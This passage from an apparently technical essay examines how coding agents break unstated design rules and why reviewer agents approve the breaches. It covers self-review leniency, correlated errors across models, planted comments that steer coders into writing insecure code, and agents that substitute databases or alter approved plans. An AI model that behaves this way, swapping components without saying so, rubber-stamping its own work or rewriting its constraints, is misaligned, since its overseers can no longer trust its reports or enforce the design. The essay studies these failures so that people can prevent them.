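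The best system was Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline, an open-source coding agent. It completed 43.6% of the tasks and met 70% of the individual constraints. It passed the entire checklist on 19.0% of the tasks.

Subtracting 19.0 from 43.6 gives 24.6 percentage points, and it is tempting to report this as the share of tasks that the agent completed without meeting the full checklist. In fact it is the lowest that share could be. The 19.0% covers all tasks, including ones where the agent obeyed every instruction but failed to fix the problem. Suppose there had been 1,000 tasks:

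| | If every full checklist came with a completed task | If 100 of them came with failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 436 | 436 |
| Full checklists | 190 | 190 |
| Completed with a full checklist | 190 | 90 |
| Completed without one | 246 | 346 |

The 24.6 points correspond to the middle column, where the overlap is as large as possible. Each failed task with a full checklist raises the number in the last row.

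In another setup, GPT-5.4 in Cline completed 36.9% of the tasks and passed the full checklist on 12.0%. Subtraction shows that it completed at least 24.9% of the tasks without passing the full checklist. But Zhu and colleagues also report that only 12.9% of its completed tasks passed the full checklist, so the share was 36.9% × 0.871, or about 32%.

Across the 18 setups with this breakdown, between 86% and 99% of completed tasks missed at least one item. These figures are weak evidence about architecture, because most of the constraints concern how the agent works, including testing (530 of 2,836), the order of work (512) and reporting (231). Only 283 concern the implementation, and 49 concern dependencies and the build. Agents did worst on reporting, where they met 41% of the constraints, compared with 64% for implementation and 72% for dependencies. A task fails the checklist whether the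 agent broke a public interface or only forgot to list the commands it ran.

ANCHOR found that completing a task hardly predicted following the instructions. On average, agents passed the full checklist only 1.7 percentage points more often on tasks they completed than on tasks they failed. This fits the tiny values of Cramér's V in SWE-Shield, although the two studies used different tasks and rules.

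Across the 19 setups, those that completed more tasks also met more of the individual checklist items, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A stronger model is therefore likely to be better at both, but a passing test result for one of its changes is still weak evidence that the change followed the rules.

### What happens when the prompt names a database

None of these benchmarks focuses on where code keeps its data. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026) is the study closest to the saved-searches example. It had agents build the backend of a small blogging service, with articles, comments and user profiles. The service always had the same 19 endpoints and had to pass the same 291 checks. These checks send web requests and inspect the responses, so on their own they can't reveal which database the service uses.

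What changed from task to task was how much of the design the prompt prescribed. Every prompt named one of eight web frameworks. Beyond that, there were four levels:

| Level | What the prompt also required |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing |
| L1 | Either a four-layer architecture or a particular database |
| L2 | The architecture and a database, or a database and an ORM |
| L3 | All three |

The database was either PostgreSQL or SQLite. An ORM (object-relational mapper) is a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows. The eight frameworks and ten permitted combinations of requirements give 80 tasks, though the more expensive models did only 16 of them.

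Agents did much worse as the requirements accumulated. Qwen3-Coder-Next, running in the agent program OpenHands, passed 73% of the checks at L0 and 28% at L3. MiniMax-M2.5 in the same program held up best, falling from 96% to 79%. Dente and colleagues found that capable setups lost an average of 30 percentage points.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites the same work for a loss of 27 points rather than 30. The two figures probably average different setups, since the mean loss is 26.6 points over all eleven setups with published scores and 29.6 without the three weakest. The weakest setups lose less partly because they start with lower scores, and one of them passed only 7% of the checks at L0. A revised result seems less likely to explain the difference, because the abstract of the version that Dente and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026 still gives 30.

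To find out which requirement did the damage, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one of them:

| Requirement added | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 points |
| An ORM | −0.6 or −1.5 points, depending on the library |

Naming a database in the prompt lowered agents' results more than anything else, even when the database was SQLite. At L0, an agent could store data any way it chose, including in the program's memory, which requires no database queries and so avoids query errors. This may explain much of the drop, but Dente and colleagues don't report what storage the agents chose when the prompt didn't specify it.

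### The agents mostly kept the database

Even when they had many rules to follow, the agents mostly used the database they had been told to use. These results came from code that didn't work rather than from agents ignoring the rules.

Dente and colleagues checked this with three small programs, which they call verifiers, for the architecture, the database and the ORM. The database verifier reads the lines that the agent added and looks for text associated with each database. In simplified form:

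```
signs = {
    "sqlite":   ["import sqlite3", "sqlite:///", "better-sqlite3", ...],
    "postgres": ["import psycopg2", "import asyncpg", "postgresql://", ...],
}

compliant = (any sign of the required database is present
             and no sign of the other one is)
```

The verifier makes an exception for Django, whose default settings include SQLite even when a later line replaces it with PostgreSQL. In a project that required PostgreSQL, the verifier would have rejected the saved-searches module because of the line `import sqlite3`.

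A run scored zero if it broke any of the rules it had been given. Removing this penalty changed a setup's average score by at most 2.7 points at any level. The average loss from L0 to L3 was 28 points without the penalty and 30 with it, so nearly all of the decline came from services that behaved wrongly. Among runs that passed the tests under at least one design requirement, at most 0.7% broke a rule.

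An analysis of failed runs supports this. Qwen3-Coder-Next, running in a simpler agent program, failed 194 of its 240 runs. GPT-5.2 sorted the failures by cause and attributed two of them (1.0%) to a broken design requirement. It classed 71% as logic errors, meaning the server started and had the right endpoints but gave wrong answers. Almost half of these errors were in database code, and they included queries that returned the wrong rows and crashes from misusing the ORM.

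The verifiers search text and don't run anything, so an agent could import the PostgreSQL driver, keep some of its data in a plain file, and still count as compliant. The 0.7% figure is good evidence that agents didn't swap one of these two databases for the other, but weaker evidence that they stored all the data in the right place.

### What this implies for a silently swapped database

The studies differ too much for anyone to average them, but putting them side by side shows how much the conditions matter.

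| Study | Were the rules in the prompt? | Passing changes that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | No | 47–65%, including changes to which no rule applied |
| He and colleagues | No | 49% |
| He and colleagues | Yes, one per task | 34% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, about ten items per task | 86–99% |
| Dente and colleagues | Yes, one to three per task | At most 0.7% |

If the prompt names the database, an agent probably won't often switch to another one without saying so. It is much more likely to use the right database badly, and tests that exercise the feature against a real database have a good chance of catching that. "Use PostgreSQL" is also easier to follow than most of the rules in SWE-Gate, because it requires only one choice and an agent can understand it without knowing the project's history.

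But Dente and colleagues made it easy for their agents to comply. The prompt said that they "MUST use the database as described below" and gave the address and password of a PostgreSQL server that was already running. The coder in the saved-searches example had no such instruction, server or login details. The study also can't show what an agent does when it knows the rule but can't connect to the database, which is when it has the most reason to substitute another one.

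There is no direct measurement of how often passing code breaks the design when nobody has told the agent which database to use. Dente and colleagues included 20 tasks in which the agent had to restore a missing feature, such as comments, to an existing layered backend that used PostgreSQL and an ORM. The prompt didn't mention the layers, PostgreSQL or the ORM, so the agent had to infer the design from the code. The best setup passed all the tests on 55% of these tasks. But the tests measured whether the code worked, and a comments feature that stored its data in SQLite could have passed them.

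The best available evidence is indirect. In SWE-Gate, leaving the rule out of the prompt raised the share of passing repairs that broke it from 34% to 49%. The rate for databases should be lower, because a database that the rest of the project already uses is much easier to discover than a reviewer's unwritten preference about error messages, but how much lower is unknown. When a change passes and the rule is known to have been missing from the prompt, someone should check where the change puts its data.

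Breaches are also probably much rarer in ordinary work than in benchmarks designed to provoke them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found new breaches of written dependency rules in only 0.29% of agent-assisted commits in real projects.

### Newer models and loops with a reviewer

Stronger models have since replaced those used in all four studies. *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that build video games, includes results for a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. On average, the model passed 93% of the checks at one of the benchmark's levels, but it met every requirement on only 26 of 47 tasks. The requirements concern games, not architecture, so this shows only that a newer model can still meet most requirements and miss an important one.

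The four studies tested single agents, which is a bigger limitation for anyone running a coding loop. No reviewer agent read the changes and sent them back, so the figures cover changes before review and don't show how many breaches a reviewer would approve. If a reviewer caught half of the breaches in SWE-Gate, the share among approved changes would be far below 34%. If it relied on the same tests the changes had already passed, the share would stay close to 34%.

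*SWE-Team-Bench* (November 2026) tests teams of agents, with separate roles for the implementer, the reviewer and the owner of the code. It gives one score for solving the task and another for respecting the owners' constraints. The constraint score covers which files the team changed and whether the right owner approved the changes, so a team could get full marks on both scores and still have put the data in the wrong database.

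## Why a reviewer agent approves the change

How many of a coder's breaches reach the main branch depends on the share that the reviewer catches. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a coder breaks a design rule in 20% of its tasks and repairs every breach the reviewer points out:

```
approved breaches = breach rate × (1 − catch rate)

reviewer catches 70%:   20% × 0.30 =  6% of all tasks
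reviewer catches 10%:   20% × 0.90 = 18% of all tasks
```

If a reviewer catches 10% of breaches, the team still merges the other 90%, despite running a review on every change.

Even a capable model can have a catch rate that low. It can approve a breach for four reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Why the reviewer misses the breach | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|
| The task and plan don't contain the design rule | Giving the reviewer the rule |
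| The diff doesn't show the existing code that the change should have used | Having the reviewer search the rest of the repository |
| The reviewer takes over the coder's mistaken reading of the task | Having the reviewer work out what the change should do before it sees the coder's account |
| The reviewer runs on the coder's model and tends to miss the same things | Using a reviewer that makes different mistakes |

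Several of these reasons can apply to one change, as they would to the saved searches. Nearly all the experiments concern the coder's account and the shared model. The argument that the missing rule and the narrow diff lead to approval is based mostly on what the reviewer receives.

### The rule isn't in the task

In most loops, a reviewer agent compares a change with the task, the plan or both. For the saved searches, neither the task nor the plan named a database. A reviewer that checks the diff against this plan will find storage for the searches, two routes and some tests, so it has good reason to approve.

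A bad plan makes this worse. If the planner had written "store searches in a local SQLite file", a change that used PostgreSQL would have looked like the mistake to the reviewer. Plans do contain invented details, such as the file paths Phoenix's planner made up when no real path matched the issue.

A reviewer with access to the repository can sometimes infer a rule from the code. If every other repository file uses the same PostgreSQL connection, a new file that opens its own SQLite database stands out. But this fails when the code is ambiguous. In the freeCodeCamp handbook's example, the project had login code for both MongoDB and MySQL, and no file recorded which one new endpoints should use. A better model, or a second one from another company, would have lacked that information too, because it would have had the same files.

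### The existing code isn't in the diff

The second mailer from the earlier example looks fine in a diff because the `notifications` module it duplicates hasn't changed and so doesn't appear there. Pandey's Salesforce post, *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, gives a similar case in which an agent adds a utility the project already has, and the code compiles. The final reviewer then has to work out whether the agent searched for existing components, which the diff doesn't record.

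*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers' comments point to code outside the change more often in larger repositories. The increase was similar for pull requests written by agents and by people in the same repositories, with an estimated ratio between the two increases of 1.06 (interval 0.92 to 1.22). Large projects therefore seem to require wider reading whoever wrote the change, and the increase may not mean that coding agents see too little of them. The comparison is imperfect because more than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts, and those developers may have filled in what the agent missed.

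Adding more code to the reviewer's prompt doesn't reliably help. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatic code review, reports that when a text search chose the extra code, it often returned code unrelated to the problem. In those cases, the reviewer was no better off than with the diff alone and reliably caught only what a diff can reveal, such as spelling errors and breaches of code style. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) tried three ways of choosing the extra code and also found that more context isn't always better.

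A specific question helps a reviewer agent more than a large amount of context. For example, before approving a new module that sends email, the reviewer can search the project for other code that sends email. *AACR-Bench* reports an advantage for agents that retrieve context as they need it. Which model the reviewer uses matters less here than whether the reviewer can search and has a reason to.

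### The coder's misreading reaches the reviewer

Suppose a shop's task says that customers can cancel an order "within a day". The shop means until midnight, but the coder takes it to mean 24 hours. It writes code that allows 24 hours, tests that try to cancel after 23 and 25 hours, and a description that says "customers can cancel for 24 hours". The reviewer sees code, tests and a description that all agree.

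Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, set out why this agreement is worth so little. In slightly simplified notation:

```
S    what the specification asks for
S'   what the coder takes it to ask for
P    the program, written from S'
T    the coder's tests, also written from S'
```

If S' differs from S, P can pass every test in T even if both P and T are wrong, because running the tests compares P with T but compares neither with S. Pandey imagines an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement early on and then does everything else consistently with that misreading. The post adds that a Salesforce team faced this challenge when it used coding agents.

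The same can happen with a design rule: the test for the saved searches read its data back from the same local file.

Two studies suggest that this is common. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model wrote code and tests together and revised them using the test results. In most of the failures, the code passed the model's own tests but failed the repository's hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared attempts at the same task and found that those ending with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those ending with the agent's own tests failing. A coder's report that all its own tests pass should therefore barely raise the reviewer's confidence in the code.

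A misreading can pass from the coder to the reviewer through the coder's conversation, the pull request's description, the tests, or the code itself. Reviewing in a fresh session removes only the conversation. Sion and April propose a stricter separation, in which a verifier writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface and freezes them before seeing any of the code.

One experiment tested independent verification on three services with 46 planted faults. A verifier in a fresh context detected more of the faults than the coder's own tests did (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons), though occasionally one of its tests had the wrong expected result. Using a verifier from another provider didn't improve detection further. The coder's original programs were correct, so the gain came from testing interactions the coder hadn't thought of. The experiment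 therefore doesn't show how often a fresh verifier would catch a real misreading by the coder.

### Reviewing in the session that wrote the code

The simplest form of self-review is to ask the coder, in the same conversation, whether its work is correct. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes models more lenient. The models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers changed only where the patch appeared: in a new conversation, in the model's previous message, or in the same message as the rating. They used the benchmark's tests to check which patches worked.

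AUROC, the measure used for the ratings, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the model saw its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its previous message | 0.92 |
| In the message it was still writing | 0.89 |

The ratings rose mostly for broken patches, where leniency does the most harm. In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the project's files that led the coder to write insecure code. In one setup, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Letting models reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

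Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect, typically changing average ratings by no more than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own earlier output, and it was much weaker when another model had written the patch. In the patch-rating test, a model scored 0.99 on another model's patches even when the conversation presented them as its own. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem.

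This is good evidence for reviewing in a fresh session. The experiments were simple, though, with a single patch and no long working session before it. They also measured correctness and security, not design.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the same arrangements on a different kind of task and found a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each artifact, 150 in total: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to consider the real environment, something a reader could misunderstand or not recover from, and a missing feature.

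Reviewers looked for these errors under ten conditions, with 90 sessions each. The table shows recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of findings that match a planted error).

| Reviewer | What it received | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The writing conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | The same, plus its first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
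| Claude, fresh session | Artifact | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Request and artifact | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 20.0% | 24.0% |

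Reviewing in a fresh session raised Claude's F1 by only 1.5 points over reviewing in the same session, and the difference was not statistically significant. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more errors. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer could see the original request, so the gain may not come from the fresh session itself.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of errors. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own genuine mistakes. Song inserted errors after the writing was finished, so the conversation contained no mistaken reasoning for the reviewer to adopt. A test with errors planted this way can't show the main benefit expected from a fresh session.

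Reviewing twice in the same conversation did worse. After a first review, the model was asked to check again from the beginning and concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned. This second pass had an F1 of 21.7%, the only score significantly different from that of a single fresh review. In the first of the three runs, the two passes together found 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh sessions found 64. An earlier preprint by the same author reported that repeated rounds increased false alarms by 62%. A second review of unchanged code in the same session therefore seems to be a poor use of a model call, though in a coding loop the coder changes the code between rounds, so the reviewer has more to look at.

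The data need some care. Song's audit of the 900 sessions found that 92% of the finding descriptions in one same-session run matched, word for word, text in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that these findings came from a model, so the run was dropped. The audit also removed 14 failed calls to the other companies' models, which the first analysis had counted as reviews that found nothing.

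Including the suspect run lowers F1 for same-session review to 24.5% and makes the advantage of a fresh session look more than twice as large. An earlier report found a significant advantage, but it used only the first run, which was the only one in which the fresh session ranked first among the four Claude conditions. Song describes the remaining Claude records as unverified because the raw model output no longer exists.

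The scoring also had problems. The program that matched findings to errors could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also counted findings as false alarms when they described real defects that nobody had planted. All the artifacts were in Korean, and the matching may have worked less well for the reviews that were in English.

### Whether models favour their own code

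Many reviewer agents come from the same product as the agent that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified pull requests that had both an agent author and an AI reviewer. The reviewer came from the same product in 95.7% of those written by GitHub Copilot, 76.5% by Devin, 54.1% by OpenAI's Codex and 0.5% by Claude Code. One product can run several models, so these aren't exact rates of same-model review, but they show that the arrangement is common.

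Models did little better than chance at recognising their own code in *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), which weakens the worry that a model recognises and prefers its own code. The study showed models one short Python program at a time and asked whether they had written it. After correction for some models' tendency to nearly always answer yes or no, accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%.

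When models had to pick their own program from a pair, they often chose the longer one. Models that wrote long code therefore seemed to recognise their own work, while models that wrote short code did worse than chance. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one.

Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models which of two programs was better, without revealing who had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek chose Claude's program from the same pairs 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so Claude favoured its own work by about 11 points. Much of this gap came from a preference for documented code. Claude's preference for its own work disappeared after the researchers removed comments, type hints and local names, without changing whether the programs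 worked. In the original comparison, none of the other models showed a clear preference for its own code when both judges' results were combined.

This fits the finding that telling a model "you wrote this" hardly changes its rating. In a fresh session, a model doesn't seem to go easy on code just because it wrote it. Most models in this test were small or fast, and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so a larger model reviewing a large diff might behave differently.

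The result also gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch design problems. A reviewer may like a well-documented module with type hints and careful error handling no matter who wrote it, and the SQLite module could easily have had all three.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even an impartial reviewer can miss what the coder missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

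Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So a team can't assume that two of the strongest models available will have different weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, and found that a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge. Code review differs from multiple choice because a reviewer can find a specific fault by reading the code, without having solved the task. But if the model that wrote the code and the reviewer both assume that a local file is a reasonable place to store data, the reviewer has no reason to look for a fault there.

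*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same pattern in programming. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs to one specification, in three programming languages, and each program was run on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

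Most of the faulty programs made a mistake in the same geometry calculation. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which using a different model doesn't remove because every model has to interpret it. But none of the accepted programs from Codex failed, so one company's agents avoided an error that several others made. Taking a majority vote among three programs also reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

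*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much majority voting improves reliability when the same model writes all the programs. Groups of five programs from one model achieved 24% of the gain expected if failures were independent, and groups from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Most of the models were older or small, and the tasks were programming-contest problems.

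Prompting a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. This suggests that giving the model that wrote the code a new role, such as "you are a strict senior reviewer", won't by itself make it notice different things. The evidence is indirect, because these prompts were for writing code, not reviewing it.

Shared mistakes matter just as much when a team adds a second reviewer. Return to the invented coder that breaks a rule in 20% of its tasks, and suppose that two reviewers each catch 70% of the breaches:

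| How the reviewers' mistakes overlap | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches | Breaches that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 70% | 1.8% of all tasks |
| Partly shared | 30% | 4.2% of all tasks |
| Identical | 0% | 6% of all tasks |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on this overlap for a panel of nine models that labelled pieces of text. Its formula estimates how many independent judges would carry the same information:

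```
effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

k = number of judges
r = average correlation between two judges' errors
```

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and two judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Correlations in code review may be higher or lower, but unanimous approval from several models is weaker evidence than the same number of independent approvals.

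### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song's experiment most directly compares a second review from the same model with one from a different model. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7%. One fresh Claude review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%, with the same number of model calls. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction), and the 95% interval for the gain ran from 6.7 to 22 percentage points.

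The headline figures come from the first run. Across different combinations of runs, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7%, and two Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The mixed pair may have done better just because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair combined two models. In that run, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which wasn't a significant difference. The two models' findings overlapped less than those of two Claude sessions, so each contributed something, but they overlapped more than unrelated reviewers' findings would. With the same individual totals, unrelated reviewers would have found about 96 errors between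 them instead of 85.

The evidence for using a different model was weaker for code alone. On the Python modules, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the request and 29.8% when it wasn't. GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials. The coverage figures combine all three kinds of artifact, so a team reviewing only code may not get the full 14-point gain.

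Errors involving the real environment in which something would run are more relevant to drift, and the saved searches fail for this kind of reason. A fresh Claude session found 13% of these errors and GPT-5.4 with the request found 26%, so even the better reviewer missed about three in four. The groups were small, and Song didn't test the difference.

Another experiment shows that it matters which model reviews which. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program. Before review, 91.4% of Claude's drafts and 71.6% of Codex's passed the hidden tests.

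| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Pass rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

Codex fixed most of its own failing drafts when it reviewed them separately, so review can help even when the same model wrote the code. Claude fixed slightly more of them, possibly because it is a stronger model. But Codex fixed no more of Claude's failing drafts than Claude did, and it broke 13 of Claude's working drafts. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a median with one that failed.

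In a normal loop, the reviewer sends comments and doesn't have to rewrite the program, which would probably prevent some of this damage. Xiang and colleagues also point out that their results don't extend to changes across a whole repository. The experiment suggests that a reviewer from another company is worth trying only if it is at least as capable as the coder.

### What a second model can't supply

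The review experiments above measured wrong answers, planted faults, insecure code and failed tests. None of them planted an architectural violation, such as a second data store or a route that skips the storage layer. They show how reviewers can share a coder's mistakes, but not how often reviewers catch drift.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer, with newer models. It studies coding agents that build on an assumption that is false. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones of the same requests, written by all ten models. The reviewers fell into two groups:

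| Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 | Accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, GPT-5.6 | Rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations |

Being stricter didn't solve the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured how well each reviewer separated the two kinds of implementation with Youden's J:

```
J = share of wrong changes rejected − share of correct changes rejected
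```

J is the share of wrong changes a reviewer rejects minus the share of correct changes it rejects, so a perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that rejects changes at random scores 0. No model scored above 0.15. At that score, a reviewer that rejected half of the correct changes would have rejected only 65% of the wrong ones. For matching pairs of correct and wrong changes, the models accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one only 4–19% of the time.

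In the invented example at the start of this section, a reviewer that accepts 77–95% of breaches would let through breaches in 15–19% of all tasks, compared with 20% without any review. Real loops may miss a different share of design breaches, because a broken assumption may be harder or easier to spot than a misplaced database. The result applies to reviewers with the same information as those in the experiment. It shows that ten current models, including several from different companies, can all be poor reviewers when they have to judge an assumption they can't check.

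Using a second model as the reviewer therefore addresses only some of the reasons a reviewer approves drift. It can catch mistakes that the coder's model tends to overlook, though the gain is limited because the two models overlook some of the same mistakes. It also starts without the coder's conversation, but so does a fresh session of the same model. Neither a second model nor a fresh session removes a misreading that the reviewer picks up from the coder's description and tests.

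A second model also can't supply a design rule that nobody wrote down, and it won't find an existing mailer if it reads only the diff. For the saved searches, the same model in a fresh session, told that all customer data belongs in PostgreSQL, would have better grounds to reject the change than another company's model given only the plan and the diff.

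## Writing the design down and settling it in the plan

A missing rule is the easiest cause to fix when a reviewer agent approves drift. A team can first describe the design in files that every agent can read, then require the planner to state its design choices and get them approved before the coder starts.

### What to write down

The team needs a map of where things are, a short list of prohibitions, and decision records that explain why the design is as it is. The map and the prohibitions go in the context file, because every session needs them. The shop's file could look like this:

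```
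## Where things are
- `routes/`: receives web requests and sends responses
- `services/`: applies the business rules
- `repositories/`: the only code that reads or writes stored data
- `migrations/`: every change to the database's structure
- `notifications/`: sends all email

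## Rules
- Do not keep customer data outside PostgreSQL (why: decisions/004.md).
- Do not import a database driver outside `repositories/`.
- Do not send email except through `notifications/`.
- Do not add a package or data store that the approved plan doesn't name.
- If PostgreSQL is unreachable, stop and report it. Do not use a substitute.
```

The map gives each folder's job and doesn't list its files. The entry "Sends all email" gives the information the coder lacked when it wrote a second mailer. The last rule applies at the point where the saved searches went wrong.

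Specific wording seems to help agents follow rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that turned its agents' past mistakes into rules. The agents followed precise rules more reliably than general guidance, and none of the banned mistakes came back in 11 recorded sessions. This is one team's observation over a short period.

The team should also check that each agent loads the file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a version of Claude Code that read `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session but not `AGENTS.md`. Adding `@AGENTS.md` to `CLAUDE.md` made it load both. When the coding agent and the reviewer agent come from different companies, a team can easily write a rule that only one of them receives.

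A decision record is a short file about one design choice. The record behind the first rule could be:

```
Decision 4: Keep all customer data in PostgreSQL
Status:     accepted, March 2026
Context:    The backend runs on four servers with separate disks.
            Deployments delete local files. Backups cover only PostgreSQL.
Decision:   New customer data goes in PostgreSQL, through `repositories/`.
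Rejected:   SQLite files, because each server would have its own copy.
Exceptions: none
```

This is the rationale in Perry and Wolf's definition of an architecture. A reason helps with cases that the rule's author didn't think of. The rule "No SQLite" leaves open whether a JSON file on the server's disk is acceptable, but the reason "four servers with separate disks" rules it out. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a census in which 74% of the directives in popular projects' agent instructions give no reason.

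Storing the records in their own folder, with a link from each rule, keeps the context file short. There is little direct evidence that records change what agents write. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo gave agents the same architecture in five formats. One format set out the decision records separately, and the best programs built from it referred to those records in code comments. But all five formats included the reasons in some form, so the experiment can't show what difference the reasons made.

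### Settling the design in the plan

A context file still leaves the coder to decide which rules apply to its task. The plan should make that decision first, while changing it costs one line of text. For the saved searches, the original plan had a line like the first one here:

```
Weak:      Add a way to store saved searches.

Repaired:  Store saved searches in PostgreSQL, in a new table added by a
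           migration. Read and write them only through a new file in
           `repositories/`, using the existing connection and retry code.
           New packages: none. New data stores: none.
```

The SQLite module satisfies the weak line but breaks the repaired one in four ways: it uses the wrong store, has no migration, puts code outside `repositories/` and adds a second copy of the retry code. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the shop could reject it for these violations.

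Every plan should answer the same three questions:

| The plan must name | Saved searches | Price alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The store for any data | PostgreSQL, new table | PostgreSQL, existing tables |
| Existing modules to reuse | Database connection, retry code | `notifications`, the saved-searches repository |
| New packages or data stores | None | None |

The second row takes the most work because the planner has to search the project before filling it in. The planner should list its search terms, such as "email" and "send", so that an empty answer means it looked and found nothing.

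In a coding loop, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The planner reads the context file and any decision record that bears on the task, searches for existing code, and answers the three questions with file paths.
2. A program rejects the plan if an answer is blank or if a module to be reused doesn't exist. This would catch the kind of invented path that Phoenix's planner produced.
3. Someone approves the plan. A person should do this at least when the plan adds a data store or a package.
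4. The program saves the approved plan and gives the same text to the coder and the reviewer.
5. If the coder can't follow the plan, it stops, and a changed plan goes through approval again.

Without step 5, a coder that can't reach PostgreSQL could edit the plan to say SQLite. *AppLooper* (2026), a loop that builds applications for a product owner, guards against this by accepting a constraint from the initial requirements only if the supporting passage appears word for word in the owner's own text. The owner's later messages can change the constraints only if they word the change as a lasting rule, with a term such as "must" or "never", or answer a request for confirmation. Test results can lead to new code but not to new constraints. The program compares a short summary of the constraints before and after every agent call and halts if an agent has altered them.

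Plans also go out of date when someone corrects the code but not the plan. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* describes a workflow that keeps the prompt in version control beside the code. Developers correct faulty logic in the prompt first and then in the code, and when they restructure the code, they update the prompt to match.

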